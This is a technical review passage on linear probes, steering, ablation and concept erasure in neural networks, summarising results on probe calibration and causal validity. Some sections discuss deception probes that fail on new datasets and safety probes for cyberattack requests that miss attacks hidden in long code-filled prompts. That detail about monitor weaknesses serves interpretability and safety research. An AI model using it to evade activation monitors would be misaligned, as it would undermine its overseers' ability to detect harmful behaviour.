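Bigelow and colleagues steered at layer 9, where their probes were close to their most accurate. This is a common way to choose a layer, but Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that it can fail badly. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, sound and images. Probes trained on emotions in sound or images, then tested on text, did best at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers. Steering towards joy at that layer raised the probability of joy that an outside classifier assigned to the generated text by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering four layers together raised it by 0.55.

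A probe at layer 27 would very probably have scored the steered activations as more joyful, because the steering vector was the difference between joyful and neutral activations at that layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering there comes too late. Words for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, so by layer 27 the next word was largely fixed.

They report similar gaps in two other models. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the best layer was 25 for probing and 15 for steering. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, it was 10 for probing and 19 for steering. The advice to steer in the middle-to-late layers is less well supported, because steering four such layers together in MiniCPM had almost no effect.

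Some parts of an activation also affect a probe much more than they affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into features, each with a direction d and a strength f. Removing a feature subtracts fd from the activation and so lowers the probe's score by f(w·d), which is the steering formula again.

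They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped between True and False:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
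|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both alignment with the probe and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features most aligned with the probe, its score shifted over three times as much as when they removed features high on both the alignment and sensitivity lists, but half as many answers flipped. A smaller disturbance does not explain the lower number of flips, because removing the aligned features took away more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%). Aligned features that were not also high on the sensitivity list ("probe-only" features) shifted the score by 0.24 and flipped 6% of answers.

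Probe-only features seem to have some effect on behaviour, since random features flipped only 1% of answers. The gap between probe-only features and those high on both lists also narrowed, to 8.5% against 12.2%, when the features were chosen on half the statements and tested on the other half. The set that moved the probe most also flipped the most answers. A large shift in the score can therefore accompany either a strong or a weak effect on behaviour. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, since removing it flipped 18.1% of answers.

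### Probes trained on steered activations

In the largest test of whether steering works, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts from using emojis to writing like a lawyer. A language model judged whether each reply was under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply was incoherent). In one version of the experiment, the steering vector was the weight vector of a linear classifier for the concept, so adding it at any positive strength must raise the classifier's score at the steered site. Yet only 11% to 23% of the replies were successful, depending on the model. These figures average over strengths that were far too weak or too strong, but a rise in the classifier's score would not have shown which strengths were too weak, too strong or effective.

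Fan and colleagues also trained probes directly on steered activations. After the model has written only a few tokens, these probes predict which of the three outcomes the judge will report, rather than detecting the concept. Their labels come from the finished text, so the arithmetic does not guarantee that they will be right. With the best choice of layer and token, they did about as well on familiar concepts as a more elaborate method that compares steered and unsteered activations. On concepts absent from training, they lost 9 to 13 points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights the three outcomes equally. The best layer and token also varied with the model and steering method, so a researcher would need labelled examples to find them each time.

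The comparison method runs the same tokens through the model with and without steering, then measures how the difference between the activations changes across layers. At the steered layer this difference is exactly αv, so its direction can't show whether steering succeeded. Later layers alter the difference, and its direction there predicted success better than its size did. The method scored about 80 on familiar concepts and 70 on new ones when the steering vectors were differences of means. It identified about nine in ten over-steered replies, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered.

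## Why can a probe that works on natural activations misread altered ones?

Training data determine a probe's weights only in the directions along which natural activations vary. In a direction where they barely vary, the probe can have a large weight that hardly affects its accuracy, so even a large test set of natural activations gives little evidence about whether that weight is right. If an intervention pushes an activation in that direction, the probe multiplies the push by the weight, and the score can then change far more than it ever does on natural activations.

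### How a minor direction comes to dominate the score

The linear discriminant, a covariance-corrected version of the difference of means, makes this easy to calculate. If the directions are uncorrelated and both classes have the same variance along each one, then

weight = difference between class means / variance within a class

Suppose true and false statements differ clearly along one direction and only slightly along another:

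| | Difference between means | Variance | Weight | Contribution to the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction one | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Direction two | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.4 |

The average scores of the two classes differ by 4.4, and almost all of that difference comes from direction one. If both classes are normally distributed and equally common, the probe is right 85.3% of the time, and a probe that used only direction one would be right 84.1% of the time. Direction two therefore looks unimportant.

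Pushing an activation by 0.5 along direction two raises the score by 20 × 0.5 = 10, more than twice the gap between the classes. For a typical false statement, the score rises from −2.2 to 7.8, and the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true rises from 0.10 to 0.9996. The same push along direction one would raise the score by only 1.

The Mahalanobis distances give little support for that near-certainty. The altered activation is 15.8 standard deviations from the average false statement and 15.3 from the average true one, so it resembles neither class. But a two-class probe can only output the odds of one class against the other, and it converts the small difference between these distances into odds of over 2,000 to 1. Those odds would be correct if the classes stayed exactly normally distributed 15 standard deviations out, which no realistic dataset could check.

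Sampling error adds to the problem. With 100 examples per class and known variances, the standard error of a weight is √(2/100) divided by the standard deviation along that direction, which is 0.14 for direction one and 4.5 for direction two. Even if the classes did not differ along direction two, the fitted weight would typically be several units above or below zero. A push of 0.5 along direction two would then move the score by about 2, and chance would determine whether it went up or down.

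In the extreme case, the training activations do not vary along some direction. Adding any multiple of that direction to the probe's weights w then changes every training score by the same constant, which the bias b can cancel. All these probes give the same scores on the training data, but an intervention along that direction can make their scores differ by any amount.

### What regularisation and mean differences change

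Penalizing large weights reduces the risk of misreading. For the linear discriminant, a common penalty adds a constant λ to each variance before dividing by it. With λ = 0.1, the weight along direction two falls from 20 to about 0.2, and a push of 0.5 moves the score by 0.1. With λ = 0.001, the weight is 10 and the same push moves the score by 5. The two probes have similar accuracy on natural activations (84.2% and 85.0%), but the second responds fifty times as strongly to the push.

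A penalised probe has exactly zero weight on any direction in which the training activations don't vary. The penalty protects much less if the researcher first rescales every activation entry to unit variance, because converting the weights back to the raw scale makes the weights on low-variance entries large again.

The difference-of-means probe does not divide by the variance, so its weights in the example are 2 and 0.02. The push along direction two moves its score by 0.01, compared with a gap of 4 between the classes. However, it can misread activations pushed along high-variance directions. In Marks and Tegmark's two-dimensional example, steering the unrelated feature would move the difference-of-means score but not the logistic-regression score.

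A small weight makes a reading stable but not necessarily correct. If later layers respond strongly to direction two, an intervention along it may change how the network treats the statement while hardly changing the penalised probe's score. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that directions in which natural activations barely vary are unimportant. This is reasonable for natural activations, but we can't use them to check whether it holds for altered ones.

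### Accurate probes on curved representations

Unlike in the examples so far, directions may vary together. Suppose a network represents a quantity t by the activation (t, t²). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads t perfectly on every natural activation. If a researcher steers the activation for t = 1 by adding 2 to its first entry, it changes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the probe reads 3. But the natural activation for t = 3 is (3, 9), and a later layer that uses the second entry would respond as if t were still 1.

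Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can easily be accurate despite this kind of curvature. They passed points from a two-dimensional square through a fixed set of random cosine functions and then through a small network. Once the network had about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly, even when the network was untrained. They also plotted the activations of a wider network, with 1,024 features, against the two recovered coordinates and the largest remaining direction of variation. The activations formed a flat plane when the network was trained and a saddle when it was untrained.

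Three proposed diagnostics aim to tell these cases apart. Reverse predictivity uses the known properties to predict the whole activation and measures how much of its variance they explain. Spectral concentration measures how far the activation's leading directions of variation are linear functions of those properties. The third trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another. A low result is evidence that the properties do not linearly account for most of the activation, but a high result does not prove that they do.

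In the simulation with 1,024 features, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for the trained network, and 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Yet a probe could read the property almost perfectly from both the untrained network and the one trained with the penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that reading a property from a low-variance direction requires a large weight, so the penalty leads the network to represent the property along directions with more variance. This works because the network and its readout train together. When a researcher fits a penalised probe to a finished network, the penalty can only shrink the probe's weights, because the network's representation is already fixed.

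Another test used DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, on computer-drawn scenes with 12 object coordinates. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the coordinates, but the coordinates explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable, because no 12 directions could capture all the variance. In one of the two drawing styles, the coordinates explained about 35% of the most that 12 directions could capture. In larger versions of the model, the probes explained more of the variance in the coordinates (91.4%, up from 85.5%), but the coordinates explained less of the variance in the activations (16.9%, down from 25.7%).

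Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering directions from representations that fail the diagnostics to work on familiar data but degrade under distribution shift or when combined. They did not test this, and all their pretrained models were vision models. Low reverse predictivity also doesn't prove curvature, because a scene contains much besides the 12 coordinates.

### Probe coefficients and the effects of interventions

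For most probes, it is hard to say what the correct reading would be after an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoided this problem by probing for a property they could measure again after the intervention, the log-probability a model gives to the right answer. They took directions from sparse autoencoders in four language models. As the probe for each direction, they regressed the log-probability on the activation's component along that direction at the last token. The slope gives the predicted change in log-probability per unit of steering.

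They then tested 380 pairs of direction and task by steering, choosing pairs with large coefficients. Each push was only a quarter of the standard deviation of natural activations along that direction. Depending on the model, the coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the actual effect, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign. The gradient, which directly measures the network's local sensitivity, had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size.

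Even a small push can cause a misreading. Guo and colleagues explain one cause with an activation whose two entries are always equal in natural data, (x, x), and an output that depends only on the second. A probe that predicts the output from the first entry has a slope of 1, because both entries rise together. Steering the first entry alone changes the probe's prediction but not the output. The altered activation may be close to natural ones, but it breaks a correlation that the probe's reading depends on.

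Another cause is that the slope across prompts may differ from the network's sensitivity at any one prompt, as happens when the response is curved. In the experiments, each of these two causes typically contributed an error of roughly half the coefficient or more. Ablation adds further error because the amount removed varies between prompts, and the network's sensitivity to the removal may vary too.

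The coefficient also depends on what else the regression includes. Guo and colleagues fitted one probe using a direction at only the last token position, and a second using the same direction at several positions. The sign of the coefficient at the last position reversed for 108 of 361 combinations, or 30%. Steering at that position had the same effect in both cases, so the two probes implied opposite effects for the same intervention in these 108 combinations. Some reversals may be noise, since Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven.

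The gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change from ablating a single feature in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes because many features were never active at the last token, the only position the probes used. For those features, the probes predicted no change, which counted as a miss.

Guo and colleagues also prove that natural activations and outputs alone generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. If the observed activations do not vary along some direction, adding a linear term along that direction to the network's response can leave the outputs on those activations unchanged. Depending on the term, the effect of steering along that direction can take any value. In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the typical steering vector's length lay outside the directions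 spanned by differences between observed activations. This figure is so high largely because the groups of prompts were small, and eleven activations can differ along at most ten independent directions. In practice, a researcher can find the effect by running the intervention and measuring the output.

### Ranking, threshold and probability

A probe can be used to rank activations, classify them, or estimate probabilities, and each use requires more than the one before. Ranking only requires positive cases to score higher than negative ones. Classification also requires the decision boundary to be in the right place. Probability estimates must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive.

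Suppose two false statements score −2 and −1 and two true ones score 1 and 2. If steering adds 5 to every score, the ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC stays at 1. But with the boundary at 0, the probe now classifies all four statements as true, each with a probability of at least 0.95. For a linear probe at the steered site, arithmetic therefore also guarantees that the AUROC against the statements' original labels won't change.

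Probabilities are especially sensitive to shifts in the score because, under the sigmoid, each unit added to the score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The shift of 10 in the earlier example therefore multiplies them by about 22,000. A standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a number T chosen to improve calibration on held-out data. With T = 2, the altered activation's score of 7.8 becomes 3.9 and its probability falls from 0.9996 to 0.98, which is still far too high for an activation that resembles neither class. A T large enough to bring it near 0.5 would also push the probabilities of natural activations toward 0.5.

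Measuring calibration also requires a clear definition of the event being predicted. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether one sampled answer is correct from how often the model answers the same question correctly. If a model succeeds 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 is perfect by the second standard. Against single answers, which are either right or wrong, the same confidence has an average squared error of 0.21. In the paper's data, questions that the model got wrong on one attempt had success rates anywhere from 0 to 1. One steered reply would likewise be a poor guide to how the network treats an input, so a calibration test under steering should sample several.

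### How probes fare on unfamiliar inputs

Most evidence about probes outside their training distribution comes from changing the inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with each threshold set on short prompts. The linear probe, which averages over tokens, had a threshold that did not transfer to long prompts. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks embedded in very long prompts full of code, presumably because averaging diluted the few tokens that mattered. A different design, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 separate readouts, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

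The probe's training data and design both made a large difference. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of the long attacks after training on short prompts. Including long prompts in training reduced this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. A version that averaged within a sliding window of ten tokens missed 3.0% without any long training examples. The information needed to detect the attacks was still readable in the long prompts, and much of the failure came from how the probes combined it across tokens.

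A probe can also rank examples wrongly, as Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe did on new dialogues. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* ("off-policy" text is text the monitored model did not write), Kirch and colleagues (2025) studied probes for eight behaviours. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter of the data changed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar reports AUROC as low as 0.147 when a probe trained on one deception dataset is tested on another. At 0.147, an honest example outscores a deceptive one about 85% of the time, so the ranking is largely reversed. This can happen if the probe has learned a feature of style or format that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

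On activations unlike its training data, a probe sometimes gets the order of its scores partly right but their scale wrong. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes drawn in one style and tested them on scenes in another. The correlation between predicted and true coordinates fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and R² fell to −58.8. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the new scenes, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. This rescaling requires labelled examples from the new condition, which a researcher who has just altered an activation often doesn't have.

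Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the calibration of linear probes on 16 image encoders. They trained the probes on clean satellite images and then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur. They reported expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. On clean images it was about 0.03 to 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud it was between 0.32 and 0.82, depending on the encoder, while average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15 and nearly all the probes were overconfident.

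Temperature scaling did not solve the problem. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images because corrupted examples would not be available before deployment. Averaging five separately trained linear probes did not help enough either, perhaps because probes with the same training data and linear form extrapolate similarly. A Gaussian-process probe, which models uncertainty about the readout itself, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

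They also found that confidence was a poor warning that an activation had moved. The rank correlation between a corrupted image's displacement and the probe's confidence was −0.07 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and −0.17 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs, where confidence fell slightly more as displacement grew. The satellite encoders' activations kept more of their original geometry under corruption, yet confident errors on strongly displaced images were over twice as common (14% of images against 6%). These are correlations from a single training run, but they are evidence against treating small displacement as a sign that a probe is still reliable. If corruption removes the information from an image but leaves its activation near that of a clean one, nothing in the activation's position would lower the probe's confidence.

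### Cases where probes transfer well

Other probes remain useful under a change of inputs. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's verdict on other models' answers was correct. They minimised the squared error of the predicted probability, which rewards calibration directly. On JudgeBench, a benchmark not used in training, the probes' calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 across six models. For every model, this was lower than the error from asking the judge for its confidence or from measuring its agreement across repeated samples.

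On RewardBench, where the judges were right more often, the same probes had a calibration error of 0.07 to 0.19, worse than the 0.01 to 0.08 for the judges' stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates, which are underconfident on easy questions. The judges' usual overconfidence happened to match their high accuracy. A probe's offset, b, also reflects how common correct verdicts were in its training data, so a change in that rate alone can worsen calibration even if the probe's direction is still informative.

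In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) report that probes transferred well in a task where a model had to remember which action went with which person or object. They fitted probes to recover the correct action from the activations, then flagged likely errors using the probe's confidence and whether the probe agreed with the model's answer. They tested the frozen probes on six models with new vocabulary, new distracting text, and a different amount of interference between the facts and the question. In every model and under each change, the probes detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.10 AUROC.

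One reason may be the training data, which paired names and actions at random in every example, so a name alone gave no clue to the answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues changed only the name in the question, most of the probes followed the new answer. In the main tests, which left the inputs unchanged, the probe's disagreement with the model's answer helped detect errors, but the probe's confidence alone improved AUROC over the model's confidence by only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

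These transfer studies all changed the inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about interventions. Even with an unfamiliar prompt or a cloudy image, the earlier layers compute the activation in the usual way. Steering or partial patching can create combinations of activation values that those layers never produce, and can break correlations that survive even a large change of input. Interventions aren't always harder for a probe, though, since a small push along a well-understood direction may disturb it much less than a million-token prompt does. Failures on new inputs show that accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence about accuracy on another, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate on steered activations.

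### Comparing probe scores with concept probabilities after steering

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, come closer to a direct calibration test. They worked at a model's final layer, where the activation determines the probability of each next token, so they could calculate a concept's probability without labelling anything. For third-person verbs, for example, they added up the probabilities of words such as "maintains" and "operates", then divided by the total for those words and their base forms, "maintain" and "operate". The calculation works equally well for natural and steered activations.

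Park and colleagues used difference-of-means probes, which separated natural test examples well. They then steered activations and compared the probe's score with the log-odds of the concept. At the same score, steered activations typically had lower log-odds than natural ones. A probability estimated from the score using the natural relationship would therefore usually have been too high for steered activations.

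An example with two words shows the mismatch. At the final layer, the log-odds between two words equal the dot product of the activation with the difference between the words' output vectors. Suppose this difference is (1, 0.5) and the probe reads only the first entry of the activation. The activations (2, 0) and (2, −2) both have a probe score of 2, but their log-odds are 2 and 1, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. If the second entry is usually close to 0 in natural activations that score 2, the probe will look well calibrated until an intervention changes that entry.

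Park and colleagues report the lower log-odds for a method they call dual steering. Instead of changing the activation directly, it adds the probe's vector to the average of the words' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, and looks for an activation that produces the new average. In practice it takes many small steps. Each solves

(C + αI)v = w

and moves the activation a short distance along v. Here C is the covariance of the output vectors under the current word probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant that keeps the equation solvable (it is not the steering strength). They prove that the exact version of the method reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change in the model's output distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

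Another theorem shows that if each output's probability splits into a concept part and an unrelated part, dual steering also disturbs the unrelated part as little as possible. The theorem assumes that all activations with the same probe score have the same concept probability, but the comparison with natural activations shows that this is false. In experiments, dual steering still preserved unrelated parts of the output better than ordinary steering did.

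The difference between the methods also shows that a score can tell us little about the rest of the output. In one example, Gemma-3-4B continued a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" before reaching the target. Dual steering moved probability more directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

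This is still a limited test of calibration. Park and colleagues plot the mismatch but don't give an average error, and they found it in the final layer of one language model and one image–text model. Most researchers steer and probe at earlier layers, where the concept's probability also depends on how the remaining layers process the altered activation. A similar test at an earlier layer would have to run the remaining layers and compare the model's outputs for natural and steered activations with the same probe score.

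## If ablation silences a probe, is the information gone?

Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as the activation (y, y), and a probe reads only the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The probe now gives every input the same score, but a new probe trained on the altered activations reads y perfectly from the second entry.

Removing a linear probe's direction w from the activations always silences that probe, because w·h becomes 0 for every input and the score equals the offset b whatever else the activation contains. Finding out whether the information survived requires another probe.

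### The refit test

Jiang (2026) ran this test in *Refit the Probe*, the source of the (y, y) example, on small networks that track a running state. In the Parity task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S₃, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects. In Dyck, it reads brackets and reports how many are currently open, up to ten. Jiang trained five four-layer designs on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each of the 15 combinations of task and design had four random seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

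Jiang fitted a logistic-regression probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on Dyck and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. In 58 of the 60 runs, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy, and only one of the other two lost much. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, and removing all the directions they span did not stop a refitted probe from working either.

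The same thing happens in larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy: What Language-Subspace Interventions Capture, Remove, and Improve*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems in eleven languages to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a ten-dimensional subspace from the languages' average activations, removed it, and tested whether probes could still identify the language. At one selected layer per model, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three models (chance is 9%) and to 95% in the fourth. Probes refitted after the removal stayed above 99.7% in every setting.

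The original probe also failed in the first three models when Punglia and colleagues removed the directions of greatest overall variance, found without language labels. Its failure therefore did not even show that the removed directions were specific to language. Some of their ablations removed only part of the subspace's contribution. This cannot erase information in principle, because if a tenth of a component remains, a new probe can recover it with ten times the weight.

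### What a change in task accuracy means

Measuring a network's task accuracy after ablating a probe's direction doesn't establish whether the network needs the property. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it does and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. In the (y, y) example, removing the first entry ruins the network's answers if later layers use that entry, even though y is still available in the second. If later layers use the second entry instead, removing the first changes nothing, even though the network depends entirely on y.

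Jiang reports that removing one direction on Dyck reduced the networks' task accuracy by nearly a third, while the refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and S₃, the drop was at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives single-direction drops on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

Behaviour can change without any loss of information. Punglia and colleagues edited the language subspace in one model at half strength, a change that later layers could in principle reverse exactly. The share of answers in the language of the question still fell from 99.8% to 80.6%.

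If removing a direction causes a large drop and removing random directions has little effect, later layers probably read that direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model, so that no layer could write it back. A behaviour the paper calls derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction, but only a refitted probe could show whether the model had also lost the information.

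### Removing every linear trace

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors, repeats the ablation until linear probes fail:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use.
3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and repeat until none does better than guessing the most common class.
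4. Combine all the removed directions into one subspace and ablate it.

In the (y, y) example, the first round removes the first entry and the second round removes the other. A third classifier finds nothing.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined this erasure with a behavioural test. They removed grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. Removing many directions damages the model regardless of what those directions encode, so as a control they also removed an equal number of random directions. In a second control, they supplied the correct value of the erased property and retrained the output step to see whether performance recovered.

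Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Supplying the correct part of speech brought accuracy to 97.3%. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that property did not harm word prediction, which apparently did not depend on it at that point.

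INLP can remove a great deal besides its target. It took out 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase parts of speech, and 738 to erase grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP and two more economical methods. With INLP, random directions did more damage than the targeted ones in two of the three. The results for parts of speech show how much the choice of method matters:

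| Erasure method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| INLP, repeated | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the repeated experiments, all three methods reduced a linear probe's accuracy to near or below that of always guessing the most common class. Yet the apparent damage from losing the property ranged from 4 to 21 points, and the original figure was 32. Much of the damage from INLP must therefore come from removing other information.

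Mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, needs fewer directions because removing a probe's direction can leave some of the feature readable. This also limits Jiang's result. In the earlier example, the activations are (t + f, f), where t is truth and f is an unrelated feature. Removing the logistic-regression direction, (1, −1), leaves (f + t/2, f + t/2), from which a new probe can still partly read t. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves (0, f), which does not contain t.

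When a property has two classes, removing the difference between their means makes the means equal, and logistic regression refit on the same data can do no better than a constant guess. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. Jiang removed only logistic-regression directions, so the refit results do not show that removing a difference of means would also fail.

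The averages may differ again on new data. Punglia and colleagues built their subspace from one set of problems and tested it on another. At the layers where it fitted the new problems worst, it captured only 24% to 45% of the variation between translations, so refitted probes could still use the rest.

*LEACE* (2023) makes the covariance between activation and label zero while changing the activations as little as possible. One version, for cases where the researcher knows each example's label z, is

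new h = h − Σ_hz Σ_zz⁺ (z − average z)

where Σ_hz is the covariance of activations with labels, Σ_zz is the covariance of the labels, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. In the first section's example, true statements averaged (4, 3) and false ones (1, −1). If they are equally common, the formula subtracts (1.5, 2) from every true activation and adds it to every false one, so both classes average (2.5, 1).

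### Jiang's results with full erasure

Jiang replaced the single direction with an INLP subspace of up to 100 directions in the small networks, whose activations have 128 entries. The relative loss is

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so a fall from 1.0 to 0.6 on Parity, where chance is 0.5, is a loss of 0.8. On Parity and S₃, erasure cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Random subspaces of equal dimension cost at most 0.04.

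Two pretrained models, fine-tuned on the tasks, gave similar results with a limit of 256 directions out of 768. Pythia-160M is a transformer.

| Task and model | Refitted probe's accuracy after erasure | Relative loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck, Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
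| Dyck, Mamba-130M | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Removing a single direction from the same Mamba model on Parity had lowered performance by 0.02%. Jiang concludes that the networks rely on representations that appeared inert under single-direction ablation.

However, only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before hitting the limit, so erasure was incomplete in most of them. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause, but that holds only if lost information caused all the damage. In the Mamba runs on Parity, a refitted probe still recovered on average 27% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, while the network kept only 11% of its advantage over chance. Some of the loss may come from the change of format, as it does with a single direction.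 Removing a third of an activation's dimensions may also leave it unlike any natural one. Removing a random subspace of equal dimension may not control for this, because that subspace may contain less of the natural variation.

The position of the erased layer is a more serious problem. In the small networks, the erasure for Parity and S₃ was nearly always at the last layer, which only a normalisation step and the output head follow. Output heads are usually linear, and a linear head is much like a linear probe. Erasing everything a linear probe can read leaves such a head little information it can use, so a large loss is almost as predictable as the old probe's silence. The pretrained Parity runs also used layers at or near the end.

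Dyck is a better test because the number of open brackets is readable earlier. Removing 32 directions from the transformer's first layer caused a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Some of the information probably remained, though, since a newly trained probe still scored 0.31 after 100 directions were removed, above the roughly 0.24 from guessing by position alone.

One small Mamba run on Parity gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions lowered a fresh probe's score to 0.514, but the network's answers did not get worse. The nonlinear normalisation step may have made parity readable again, or the probes may have missed information the head could use.

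### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose true statements have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so logistic regression gives every statement a 0.5 probability of being true. But the product of the two entries is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A small nonlinear network can learn this product, and so can the MLP in a later layer.

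Real representations contain such traces. After INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from word vectors fell from 100% to 49.3%, but Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to block nonlinear classifiers too by using kernels, similarity functions that let a linear method work with nonlinear features. This usually hindered a classifier that used the same kernel as the erasure, but a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel they had used.

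Jiang, citing this result, calls the removal of nonlinear traces an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, have since come much closer to removing them. On three datasets, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 points above chance, and the new method brought them close to chance. How much other information was lost depended on the model and on whether the method could use labels for the task it was meant to preserve. The method uses a series of small networks to turn the activations into new features, which the original model's later layers could not take directly as input. It is therefore more useful for testing whether information is present than whether the model needs it.

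Later layers can also make an erased property linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. Those layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces, or from BERT's special marker tokens, which the ablation left unaltered. Refitting a probe only at the ablated site would miss this recovery, so refitting at later layers is also worthwhile.

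### Two faults in the instrument

Ablating a single direction can fail when researchers fit the probe to activation entries rescaled to unit variance. Converting the weights back to the raw scale divides each one by its entry's standard deviation, so the largest weights can end up on entries that barely vary, as in the previous section.

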